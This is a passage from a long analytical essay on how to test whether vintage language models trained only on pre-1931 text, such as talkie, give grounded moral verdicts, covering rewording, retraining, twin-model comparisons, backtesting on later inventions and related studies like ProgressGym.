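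Such a split may reflect a real disagreement in the period, since Americans were already arguing about euthanasia in 1906, when Ohio's legislature considered a bill to allow it. A reader can check whether both answers appear in print from the time, with similar reasons. A split on the widower's machine can't be checked this way, and it could also mean that the old text provides no basis for either answer.

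Twenty-five draws are also too few to measure a split well. If 15 of them condemn the company that sells the machine, the model's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent, so the draws don't establish which verdict is more probable. Because Talkie's weights are public, a researcher can avoid this problem by asking for a one-word verdict and comparing the total probability of "wrong", "wicked" and "improper" with that of "harmless" and "proper".

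Returning the same verdict every time is weak evidence that a model's verdict is grounded. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows that most of the models it covers lean strongly towards one action in each scenario, and that larger models do so more. But a strong lean doesn't show where the verdict came from, since the minimum-norm learner in the two-feature example is also perfectly consistent.

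### Changing what should not matter

Rewording a case is a harder test, and its results need to be compared with how often the verdict changes when the same wording is repeated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They changed how each story was told but not what happened, and collected verdicts from four modern models. On unchanged stories, the models contradicted themselves 8.3 percent of the time on average.

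Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, no more than repeating the same prompt would. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3 percent. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent and produced more verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. The order of verdict and explanation has nothing to do with any era's values. *Time Machine Experiments* always put the verdict first, so some of talkie's verdicts might have been different if the explanation had come first.

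Point of view is less clearly irrelevant, because a reader may reasonably be more suspicious of a man who tells his own story than of a neutral report about him. Before running the test, researchers have to decide which changes should not affect the verdict, and for a vintage model they have to use the standards of the period. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 of the edited stories, and both judged that every one kept the original conflict. A historian would have to check restatements in the language of 1930 in the same way.

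A verdict can also change because the model has misread the question. *Time Machine Experiments* tried two to five wordings of each sentence. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as though it were about childbirth, so the paper added the word "deliberately". Different verdicts on those two wordings would not show whether talkie's verdict on abortion is arbitrary.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) added emotional pictures and stories that had no bearing on the question to existing tests of moral judgment. These additions shifted models' judgments by over 30 percent, even in unambiguous scenarios. Irrelevant things sway people too, and Zhang cites research in which the smell of cinnamon rolls affected moral judgments. A model swayed this way may therefore be imitating people quite well, but its verdict still isn't one that the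 people of 1930 would have defended as theirs.

For the widower, irrelevant changes might include his town, his former trade and the day he pays his fee. Replacing "automaton" with "companion" doesn't count as irrelevant, because it changes what the machine is compared to. The test also needs changes that ought to matter, such as the widower believing that a real woman is writing the replies, or the company selling his secrets to his creditors. If the verdict stays the same under the first set of changes and becomes harsher under the second, it at least depends on something morally relevant.

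Asking a model the same question several times can help predict which verdicts will change when the story is edited. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, a model was more likely to change its verdict after an edit if it had contradicted itself on the original story, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, a group that would include "There is no harm in it", changed 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one side.

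### Training the model again

Every test so far uses a single trained model, and its verdict may depend partly on the random seed used in training. Training several copies on the same text with different seeds shows whether it does. *PolyPythias* (2025) did this for modern text, with ten training runs at each of five model sizes. No vintage model has been trained that many times. Liu trained Lüshi-1840 once, although training ten copies of the smaller 294-million-parameter version would take only about 40 hours on one processor.

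If only five of the ten copies condemned the company, the verdict would be arbitrary by definition. Ten matching verdicts would be fairly good evidence that the seed doesn't matter, but at the 95 percent confidence limit, another copy could still have up to about a 26 percent chance of disagreeing. Copies can also agree because they share a training method, as in the two-feature example, where every run that starts with both weights at zero gives the machine the same score.

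Later training also adds randomness. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the same instructions with three different seeds and measured cognitive biases like those psychologists study in people. The scores varied moderately between seeds, but their averages matched the original model's pattern well. Averaging is a sensible way to measure a general tendency but a poor way to settle a single case. Five condemnations and five acquittals average to mild disapproval, a verdict none of the models gave.

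A second form of retraining changes which books the model learns from. Researchers could divide the archive at random into halves and train several copies of the model on each. To keep the halves from overlapping, they would have to put all of an author's works, including reprints, in the same half. If the halves lead to different verdicts, the cause is probably a few texts that only one half contains, perhaps "The Sandman". Matching verdicts would show that the result doesn't depend on which books survived, though both halves would still leave out people who never published.

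Splitting the training text by genre, rather than at random, tests whether different kinds of writing lead to different verdicts. If a model trained on novels condemned the company and a model trained on law reports didn't, that would not make the verdict arbitrary, since novelists and judges in 1930 may have disagreed. But "the verdict of 1930" would be too broad a label for either model's answer.

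Researchers can also vary the cutoff. *Time Machine Experiments* proposes a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, and argues that this would separate the effect of the date from a model's other properties. Verdicts on divorce should change across the series roughly as published opinion did. The verdict on the widower might go from condemnation in 1900 to approval in 1910 and back to condemnation in 1920. If the copies at each cutoff agree, something in each decade's text is responsible, though not necessarily its values. If they disagree, the apparent changes may be noise.

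A later cutoff also means more text. Liu controlled for part of this by training each of the three small models on 2.36 billion tokens, including repeats. But the corpus ending in 1644 had only 773 million tokens, so its model went through the text about three times, while the model for the corpus ending in 1840 went through its text about twice. A difference between these two models could therefore come from the variety of the text as well as its date.

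By definition, a grounded verdict also depends on what the era's texts valued, and none of these tests fully checks that. A researcher could test it directly by removing the passages that condemn flattery and paid affection, replacing them with the same amount of other text from the period, and training again. If the model still condemns the company just as strongly, its verdict didn't depend on those passages. It might still depend on related passages that the search missed, because writers express values through how a story treats its characters as well as through open condemnation. If the condemnation disappears in most copies, and removing an equal amount of writing on gardening has no such effect, that is about as strong as experimental evidence can be that the verdict depends on the period's values.

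### Comparing with a twin

A verdict that stays the same after retraining may still come from something shared by all models of that design. Comparing talkie with its matched twin would show how much of the verdict comes from the old text. The builders offer the twin for "controlled comparisons" on their Hugging Face page, talkie-lm.

*Time Machine Experiments* instead used GPT-5.5 as its modern model. This is reasonable for showing people a contrast but weak for explaining it, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and was trained to converse. In 94 of 300 draws, GPT-5.5 also commented on the question without taking a position, so the team limited it to two options. Some of the disagreement between the two models may therefore come from post-training and this forced choice. The team acknowledges that its design can't isolate the effect of the training cutoff, and proposes a comparison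 with the twin.

If several copies of talkie's base model condemn the company and several copies of the twin do not, the training text explains the difference. But web pages differ from old books in subject, genre and scanning errors as well as in values. A better twin would learn from modern books and newspapers with artificial scanning errors added.

Suppose instead that both condemn the company. The verdict might rest on a value that people held in 1930 and still hold, a tendency of the design, or a loaded word in the restatement. Agreement with the twin means that the comparison shows nothing specific to the era, but it doesn't make the verdict arbitrary.

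### Does the model signal that it is out of its depth?

A careful person who knew nothing about talking machines might admit that before giving an opinion. If a frozen model's output included such a warning whenever its training text contained little relevant material, many of these tests would be less urgent.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this in April 2026. They trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the old literary language, after removing all English letters and Arabic numerals. They then wrote three groups of 92 short descriptions of events:

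- real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out of Longxi;
- invented events, such as an emperor ordering the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire;
- mixed events, in which a real person does something fictional, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presenting the art of flying.

The model's average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones. None of the complete real descriptions occurred more than once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them. It may still have relied on familiar phrases, because "Huo Qubing marched out of Longxi" appears 40 times and "conquer the Arab Empire" never does.

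Chen and colleagues looked for expressed doubt by collecting 30 to 50 answers to each prompt and counting phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These appeared in 8.3 percent of answers to familiar questions but only 3.5 percent of answers to unfamiliar ones, which they call the humility paradox. Officials in old Chinese texts often wrote "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, so the phrase is associated with familiar kinds of question. The two rates are averages over seven stages of a single training run, and the team treats the difference as only suggestive.

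They ran similar tests on seven other models, with 30 descriptions in each group and a separate set of questions to test for doubt. The ratios in the table compare average perplexity with the average for real events.

| Model | Language | Parameters | Invented/real | Mixed/real | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' model | Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 4.24 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
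| GPT-2 Small | English | 124 million | 1.70 | 2.57 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | English | 355 million | 2.09 | 3.24 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | English | 774 million | 2.47 | 3.78 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | English | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 3.87 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | Japanese | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | Japanese | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
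| rinna 1B | Japanese | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 1.71 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Six of the eight models separated real from invented history; the exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models. No model's outputs expressed doubt significantly more often on unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL's rate of expressing doubt was higher on those questions, but the difference is well within what chance would produce. Given the prompt "The population of Mars is approximately", it continued with 6.6 billion.

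The Chinese model wrote just as fluently about things it had no basis for. Given a prompt in which the explorer Zheng He brings home the art of flying, it described a trial in the palace gardens and an order for ten flying boats. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it began its answer with "Yes" and went on to discuss filial piety.

The study detects doubt by counting set phrases, which is a crude method, and its largest model has about an eighth of talkie's parameters. Liu also points out that the team did not date its corpus, so the model has no known cutoff. But the study doesn't need a known cutoff to show its main result, that a base model's probabilities can contain a warning that never appears in its text.

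A researcher could treat high perplexity as a warning, but it isn't reliable for single cases. One prompt in Chen and colleagues' supplement asks what artificial intelligence is. Its perplexity was 65, below the average for invented history, and the answer was about Buddhist wisdom. The Chinese term consists of old characters, and the prompt used a traditional question-and-answer form. A threshold that caught most invented events could easily have let this question through. The widower's case might also get through if it were restated in good 1930 prose.

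Post-training can teach a model to express doubt. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training taught GPT-3 to state confidence levels that matched its accuracy fairly well. That method needs questions with known answers, which new moral cases lack. Talkie's post-training used Claude as a judge, so any doubt Talkie expresses in conversation might also reflect Claude's style.

### Backtesting on situations that were once new

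Researchers could test a model's moral verdicts the way investors backtest a trading rule on past prices, without using knowledge of what happened next. They would choose situations that first arose after 1930, describe them in the language of the time to a model trained only on text up to 1930, and compare its verdicts with the earliest polls on them. This is the strongest test available because the situations are new to the model and people's later judgments of them are known.

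The atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill and organ transplants are all candidates, but they test different things. The pill was a new method of contraception, which people were already arguing about in 1930. The Anglican bishops accepted contraception in some circumstances that August, and Pope Pius XI condemned it on 31 December, the last day that talkie's training text covers. A model could therefore do well on the pill by repeating what people thought of older methods. Transplants are more like the widower's machine, because they separated operating on a person from doing it for that person's good. The two had nearly always gone together, apart from small exceptions such as taking blood for a transfusion, until surgeons in Boston removed a healthy man's kidney in 1954 to save his twin brother.

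Suppose researchers assemble 40 such cases and the model's verdict matches the majority in the earliest poll on 26 of them. If each match were a coin flip, the probability of doing at least this well would be

$$P(X \ge 26) = \frac{1}{2^{40}}\sum_{k=26}^{40}\binom{40}{k} \approx 0.04$$

By a common convention, a probability below 0.05 counts as significant. Talkie's five matches in eight on older practices came nowhere near that.

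But a coin flip is too easy to beat. If the public approved of 25 of the 40 new things, a rule that always answers "approve" would score 25 without any knowledge of 1930. Modern survey research uses harder standards. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares models' predictions of a person's answers with two simple alternatives: the frequencies of other people's answers, and a regression (a standard statistical formula) based on the same personal details. *Matching-LLM* (2024) shows that answers to earlier surveys can come close to later averages without a language model, for example on several questions about trust. For the pill, the equivalent rule would be to copy the period's judgment of older contraceptives.

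The twin is another good baseline, because it receives the same restatements and so has the same chance to pick up a hint from a loaded word. Suppose it matches 24 of the 40 polls. Both models are right on 18 cases and wrong on 8, talkie alone is right on 8, and the twin alone is right on 6. Only the 14 cases on which one was right and the other wrong can show which is better. If they were equally good, talkie would win at least 8 of those with a probability of

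$$P(Y \ge 8) = \frac{6{,}476}{2^{14}} \approx 0.40$$

The result looked significant compared with coin flips, but it is now quite ordinary. Talkie would have to win 11 of the 14 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

A convincing test would probably need many more cases. If talkie were right 10 percentage points more often than the twin, and exactly one of them were right on 30 percent of cases, researchers would need about 180 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Several questions about the same invention would provide less evidence than the same number about different inventions, because a model that misjudges one use of the bomb will probably misjudge others.

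The twin has an unfair advantage because its web text may describe Hiroshima and even report the polls. Talkie could therefore reflect the values of 1930 perfectly and still do worse than the twin. The most useful cases are those where opinion has changed since the first poll, because a twin that reflects present values should give a different answer from that poll's unless it has learned the old result.

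No study published by early December 2026 appears to have backtested moral verdicts in this way. The poll comparison in *Time Machine Experiments* comes closest, but contraception and capital punishment were already familiar in 1930. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) uses predictions that models made during the 2024 American election campaign, before the exit polls existed, so the models could not have copied the results. But the questions are about how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) covers opinions on policy, and compares a model whose training text runs to October 2023 with a survey from 2022. That text may have included summaries of the survey, as the paper acknowledges.

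### What the atomic bomb would test

Even a single case, such as the atomic bomb, is difficult to score. In August 1945, Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of using it on Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved.

A 1930 model might well return the opposite verdict and condemn the bomb. Many writers of the 1920s were horrified by the bombing of cities, and in 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorise civilians. The model would then fail the backtest, even though its verdict was consistent with much of what people had published before 1931. By 1945 Americans had been through nearly four years of war, and their judgment had changed as well as the technology.

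The people polled were also judging a bomb that seemed to have ended the war. Gallup suggests that approval was so high because interviewers asked just after Japan's emperor had announced the surrender. Its own table dates the interviews to 10–15 August, which would put most of them before the announcement, but newspapers had reported Japan's offer to surrender from 10 August. In August 1950, when American-led forces faced possible defeat in Korea, Gallup found 60 percent against using the bomb there and 28 percent in favour. Restating the case only as whether a nation may destroy a city with one bomb leaves out the facts that separated these two majorities.

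American opinion of the 1945 bombings later changed a lot, which makes the case useful for telling talkie from its twin. Approval was 57 percent in 2005 and 46 percent in 2015, the latter figure from *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* by CISAC, a Stanford research centre. In Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views*, 35 percent say the bombings were justified, 31 percent say they were not, and a third are unsure. The question wording differed between surveys, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

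Talkie is a doubtful subject for this case because some details of the Second World War leaked into its training text. The idea of atomic bombs also wasn't wholly new by its cutoff, since H.G. Wells had imagined them in *The World Set Free* in 1914. TypewriterLM's cutoff falls just before that novel, but leaves more than thirty years for values to change before the poll. A version of Ranke-4B with a cutoff shortly before 1945 would leave less time for that change.

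To measure how much values moved, researchers could also pair each new case with a familiar one from polls of about the same date, such as ordinary bombing raids for the atomic bomb or older contraceptives for the pill. Suppose a model matches 80 percent of the polls on familiar practices and 60 percent on new ones. The misses on familiar practices would reflect changing opinion, gaps in the archive and the model's own weakness. The further 20-point drop would be a rough estimate of the effect of novelty. If the model did equally badly on both, its failures on the new cases would be little evidence about whether old values can extend to them.

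### When all the models share a bias

Most of these tests compare one model with another, so they can miss an error that all the models make. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families moral choices in which each option appealed to a different value. Nearly all of them most often chose care and fairness, and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. This agreement doesn't show that loyalty matters little, because it may come from similar training text and post-training. Liu makes the same reservation about surprisal, where five modern reference models gave almost identical results but could still share a bias.

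Vintage models have different training text, but most use the same basic design and next-word objective. In the two-feature example, a change of scale was enough to alter the machine's value. Researchers can make comparable changes to a real model by using another tokenizer, design or method of adjusting the weights. If one of these changes reverses the verdict on the widower in most copies, the earlier agreement came at least partly from how the models were built. If the verdict stays the same under all of them, a shared bias is less likely, but a tendency common to every method they tried could still produce it.

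## What a disagreement with present judgment shows

Suppose a 1930 model condemns something that people now accept, and its verdict stays the same when the question is reworded and the model is retrained. People today know things that nobody knew in 1930, the questioner had to restate the case in old words, and the model may misrepresent its era. Any of these could produce the disagreement even if nobody's values have changed, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that AI has changed people's judgment.

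### Dividing a gap of 40 points

The gap between the model's verdicts and present ones can be written as a sum:

$$G = V + K + R + E$$

Here *V* is the part of the disagreement due to changed values, *K* the part due to new knowledge, *R* the part due to the restatement, and *E* the part due to the model's error about its own period. Only *V* is drift, meaning a change in what people value.

In an invented example, researchers write 100 cases about companion chatbots, including the widower's, and ask in each whether the company has done wrong. Most of a panel of present-day raters answer yes in 30 cases, while a 1930 model answers yes in 70. Counting cases avoids comparing the model's probability of answering yes with the percentage of raters who do.

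The researchers first give the model facts that the panel had, for example that nobody is hidden behind the machine and that customers can cancel at any time. This moves its answers from something like a first reaction towards a considered verdict, and it now condemns 58 cases. Next, they write four more wordings of each case, without moral vocabulary, and take the most common verdict across the five, which lowers the number to 47. Finally, they give the model 100 familiar cases about flatterers, matchmakers and sellers of quack remedies, for which statutes and newspapers show what people thought at the time. According to that record, people condemned 50 of these cases, while the model condemns 62. If the model is too harsh by the same margin on the new cases, 12 of its 47 condemnations are errors.

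| Step | Cases the model condemns | Gap to the panel's 30 | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restatement | 70 | 40 | – |
| Facts supplied | 58 | 28 | *K* = 12 |
| Wordings varied | 47 | 17 | *R* = 11 |
| Known error subtracted | 35 | 5 | *E* = 12 |

Changed values might explain the remaining five points, but chance could easily account for them too. Suppose that after the rewording the model alone condemned 27 of the new cases and the panel alone condemned 10. On the familiar cases, the model alone condemned 22 and the record alone condemned 10. The 95 percent interval for *V* then runs from about −11 to 21 points. The researchers couldn't confidently call the remaining difference drift, but they couldn't rule out a drift of 20 points either.

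The corrections can also widen a gap. If the model had condemned 12 fewer familiar cases than were condemned in the record, the last step would have added 12 points instead of subtracting them. *V* would be 29, with an interval from about 13 to 45, and the researchers would have good evidence of a change.

The order of the steps affects the split between *K* and *R*. A sentence saying that nobody is hidden in the machine may have little effect if the rest of the wording suggests an impostor. If the researchers had varied the wording first, that step might have removed 18 points and adding the facts only 5. The total would still have been 23, so the estimate of *V* would be the same.

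Two assumptions matter more. One is that the model errs as much on new cases as on familiar ones, though it may well err more on new ones. The other is that the researchers can tell a fact from a value. It is a fact that some widowers say the machine comforts them. "The machine is good company" is a value judgment on the question in dispute, though it sounds like a fact. If the researchers included it among the facts, they would count a change in values as new knowledge, and their table would not show the drift.

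A large *V* would still not implicate AI, because so much else has changed since 1930.

### When the old verdict is the worse one

Talkie also produces objections to marriage between people of different races. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. Much of the gap between talkie and the present on this question is therefore a real change in values, and few people now would call it a corruption. Someone who treated every departure from 1930 as damage would have to include this one. A disagreement with a frozen model can show at most that judgment has changed, not that it has got worse.

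This objection assumes that moral progress is possible, which not everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress describes critics who see history as contingent or even tragic, but also a revival of the idea among moral and political philosophers over the past decade. Even so, a sceptic about progress can't easily defend the frozen model's judgment, because if no set of values is better than another, values have not become worse since 1930 any more than they have become better.

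The LessWrong post *for the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* distinguishes two kinds of moral change. Some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, improve the treatment of people whom society used to treat badly. The post argues that almost anyone in history would have agreed that a slave should be freed if this would benefit the slave without harming society. Defenders of slavery mostly claimed that slaves were better off enslaved, or that other people gained enough to justify it. The post suggests that on other questions values simply shift, with no such improvement. People from the past might be horrified at how rarely their descendants see their second cousins, and different cultures strike different balances between honesty and tact.

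In the comments, a reader objects that some people valued the racial order for its own sake, and quotes a defender of slavery who said Mississippi would rather see its white population die than live as equals. Better information would not have changed that man's mind. Another reader points out that if values merely change, calling the change degeneration only means that they are now further from one's own.

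The sorting still helps with the two cases. Talkie's reason for its verdict, a supposed lack of harmony, is a prediction about couples. Where those marriages did suffer, other people's hostility was often the cause, and the couples gained by being free to marry. Acceptance of the widower's machine is harder to place because nobody yet knows enough about the reason for it. It resembles the first kind of change if people have learned that the lonely do better with such machines, and the second if they have merely come to prefer tact to honesty.

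Measuring a change in moral attitudes more precisely doesn't show whether they improved or got worse. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, tracked moral attitudes in two centuries of English books without asking a model for verdicts. For each decade, they represented words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and measured whether a word such as "slavery" lay nearer to words for virtue or words for vice. "Slavery" was on the border in the early 1800s and deep among the vices by 2000, while "democracy" moved from the bad side to the good. When tested on known moral words from the 1990s, the method classified them correctly as good or bad 90 percent of the time. However, "cheerfulness" and "candour" are among the ten words it found moving fastest towards the bad side, so it may also pick up changes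 in how writers use words.

### Raising a question without deciding it

Someone who wants to use a frozen model can reply that its verdict needs no authority, because it only raises a question that people today answer with their own reasons. On marriage between races, they can answer quickly and keep their view. On the widower, the model's output might include the old objection to flatterers. If today's raters have a good answer to it, they keep their verdict and lose only a little time. If they find that they had stopped thinking about the objection, the output was useful.

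The reply works for an old verdict that is grounded but mistaken. It works much less well for an arbitrary verdict, because the result of a coin flip can also differ from present judgment and lead people to question it. A disagreement is worth investigating only if it is more likely when present judgment is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose exposure to AI has distorted the panel's judgment in 20 of the 100 chatbot cases, though nobody knows which. A model with grounded verdicts disagrees with 80 percent of the distorted judgments. It also disagrees with 30 percent of the sound ones, because people in 1930 had faults too. A model with arbitrary verdicts disagrees with half of the judgments in each group.

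| Model's verdicts | Disagreements with the 20 distorted judgments | Disagreements with the 80 sound judgments | Share of disagreements that reveal a distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Arbitrary | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Reviewers who look into the grounded model's 40 disagreements find a distortion in two cases out of five, twice the rate in randomly picked cases. Reviewers who look into the arbitrary model's 50 disagreements find distortions no more often than they would by picking cases at random. The reply therefore gives no reason to consult a model whose verdicts are arbitrary, even though nobody has treated the verdicts as authoritative.

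A model may raise a good objection even when its verdict is arbitrary. A reader can judge the objection on its merits, or look for it in books from before 1931, as with William James's remark about the automatic sweetheart. But the support for the objection then comes from the argument or the book rather than the verdict, and a capable modern model asked for objections to companion chatbots would probably list more of them. The label "1930" could also mislead people by making a random objection look like part of a tradition. Researchers could reduce that risk by showing people only the verdicts on which retrained copies of the model agree, and by reporting how many cases they left out.

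### ProgressGym and what followed

The best-known earlier attempt to use historical models for AI alignment had almost the opposite aim. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried about "value lock-in", in which AI systems trained on present preferences entrench present moral mistakes, as they would have entrenched slavery if they had existed early enough. They wanted AI to learn how values change so that it could keep up with moral progress or even anticipate it.

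"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses 38 gigabytes of text, mostly in English, dated from 1221 to 2022 and divided by century. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, two models were made by training two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, further on that century's text. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of each period. They are not frozen models in the sense used here, because Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text.

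Modern language also got into the historical text. Qiu and colleagues used another model, Mistral-7B, to clean up the documents and translate old English into modern English. One of their sample texts, dated 1269, is an English translation of a Franciscan allegory with a transcriber's note at the top. When the larger thirteenth-century model was asked how God and the king are related, its answer described what people believe "in many monarchies", a phrase more likely to come from a modern encyclopedia than from a subject of Henry III.

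To compare values, the team asked the models 5,104 multiple-choice questions and condensed the answers into 19 scores, including ones for loyalty and avoiding deception. They used GPT-4 to remove questions that depended on knowledge of a particular period. This made the centuries comparable, but it also excluded the new situations that a pre-AI judge would have to assess.

The three tasks each advance one century at a time. In the first, called Follow, an AI system learns from the answers of each century's model and has to match its values. In Predict, it scores higher for matching the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the AI system learns from the simulated people, and their model then trains on the AI system's answers. The score depends on how close the simulated people's values come to those of later centuries.

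The simplest method retrained the AI system on each century's preferences. A second extrapolated past trends. Suppose the eighteenth-century model preferred one answer, recorded as −1, and the nineteenth-century model preferred the other, recorded as +1. A straight line through those two points predicts +3 for the twentieth century, so the training repeats that example three times. A third method fitted a curve through three centuries instead of a line through two.

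The best scores were 7.0 out of 8 on Follow, 31.7 out of 45 on Predict and 39.0 out of 45 on Coevolve. Straight-line prediction never scored highest. Retraining on current preferences did best in some comparisons and the curve did best in others, often by small margins, and the team calls the results exploratory. The high score on Follow is also less impressive than it looks, because the century models resembled one another so closely on basic moral questions that a system that ignored history would do fairly well. The team thought basic morality might really have been that stable, but acknowledged that their models had a limited ability to reflect historical values and trained a second set to try to improve this.

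They also describe new concepts as a fundamental challenge for the approach. Arithmetic can extend a trend in attitudes to punishment, but no trend contains a concept that nobody has thought of yet. Such concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress, so a project with nine centuries of text faced the same difficulty as the widower's machine.

Later work turned to how AI might be changing values now. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group in which one AI adviser learns from many people and they learn from it. Everyone treats the adviser's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so the group counts the same evidence over and over. With *N* members including the AI, the group settles on a false belief when

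$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving the other's belief full weight. With 100 people, both values only have to exceed 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and other forces that might pull people back to the truth.

The team then examined a year of chatbot conversations by 167,062 people. After each of three updates to the GPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards. Over the whole period, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. What people type into a chatbot also depends on what they use it for, so a narrower range of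 messages need not mean that their values have changed. This is early and mixed evidence for the premise that makes an unexposed judge attractive.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) uses a group's past values and major social events to simulate how its values develop. Like ProgressGym, it treats moral change as something to learn from, whereas a frozen model is supposed to stay unchanged.

### Talking with 1930

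For a frozen model to raise questions, people have to see the questions as being about themselves. *Time Machine Experiments* provides some evidence on whether they do. Its team recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model and then tried to guess how it had completed four of the 12 moral sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and got feedback after every attempt. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

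The experiment was about the illusion of moral decline, the common belief that people used to be better than they are now. Before and after the session, participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Using talkie lowered the rating for people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while using GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings for people today did not change significantly in either group. Among those who used talkie, the share who thought people value morality less now than a century ago fell from 61 to 41 percent.

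Participants' values seem to have changed very little. Talkie's users agreed more strongly than GPT-5.5's, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, that the session had changed how they saw the past and present. They agreed only 0.25 points more strongly that it had made them reconsider their own perspectives and values, a difference that chance could explain. These results are self-reported, since the team did not measure participants' moral views before and after. Some participants described more general reflection, and one wondered which current beliefs future generations would find shocking.

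People apparently took talkie's answers as information about 1930. They often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, topics on which they could expect to disagree with its answers, and some challenged its replies. They might treat a verdict against companion chatbots the same way. A user who has just read talkie's answer about interracial marriage has an easy reason to dismiss its answer about the widower, even if the second answer is grounded and worth considering.

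However, the experiment wasn't designed to make anyone reconsider. It rewarded participants for predicting the model, and the sentences covered subjects many people already have firm opinions about. The two models disagreed on most of them, so participants saw an unusually sharp contrast between the periods. The team took its final measurements within minutes of a single session. Talkie's users also knew that their model was historical, so the label may have caused part of the effect.

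A better test of reflection would use a subject people are less sure about, such as the widower's machine. Researchers could show two groups the same objection to it, telling one group that it came from a 1930 model and the other that it came from a living critic, and record their verdicts before, after and a month later. A third group could read the opposite verdict with an equally fluent reason, also attributed to 1930. If both verdicts moved people equally, a frozen model could prompt reflection even if its verdict wasn't grounded, but it could mislead people just as easily.

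### Other points of comparison

Dated opinion polls avoid both the restatement and the model's error, because real people answered a known question at a known time. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey, which has run in seven waves since 1981. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country, and repeated questions keep their old translations. No wave from before chatbots can include a verdict on the widower, but polls can track the values behind such a verdict. If people's answers about friendship and honesty were the same shortly before and well after 2022, a large shift in how they judge chatbots would probably be due to something other than a change in those values, such as new knowledge.

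A model whose training data ends just before chatbots arrived can judge the new case directly, and can help separate the effect of chatbots from that of earlier changes. Suppose the researchers in the invented example had found the 29-point change in values, and a 2021 model, corrected in the same way, condemned only 3 more cases than the panel did. About 26 of the 29 points would then have arisen before 2022, so chatbots could not have caused them. With 100 cases, the remaining 3 points would be too few to distinguish from chance. However, a 2021 model's training text already discusses AI, so the model would not be wholly unexposed to the subject.

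A series of this kind built from archived commercial models could mislead, because a difference between an old chatbot and a new one may reflect a company's methods more than any change in the public. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) shows that the values expressed by successive GPT models grew more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Training models to follow instructions also moved their values, in directions that differed from one model to another. Base models from a family that used the same recipe every year, such as DatedGPT, would be a fairer comparison.

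Unlike a frozen model, living people who have hardly used AI can ask how the machine works, hear from its customers and the company, and defend their verdict against objections. But they aren't a random sample. Some avoid chatbots because they already disapprove of them, and others are older or poorer than most users, so a difference between them and heavy users may have existed before either group tried AI. They have also heard about chatbots from friends and the news.

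Random assignment would remove the first of these problems. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use chatbots, give a random half of them a companion app for six months, ask the rest to go without, and then have everyone judge the same 100 cases. On average, the two groups would differ only in their use of the app, so the researchers could estimate its effect without old text or restatement. Qiu and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots in general, with a browser extension that alters the answers some users see. An extension that made the chatbot less flattering for half of its users could test whether constant agreement changes what people accept from a friend. Such an experiment would miss any changes that had already affected both groups before it began, because it can only detect changes that happen while it runs.
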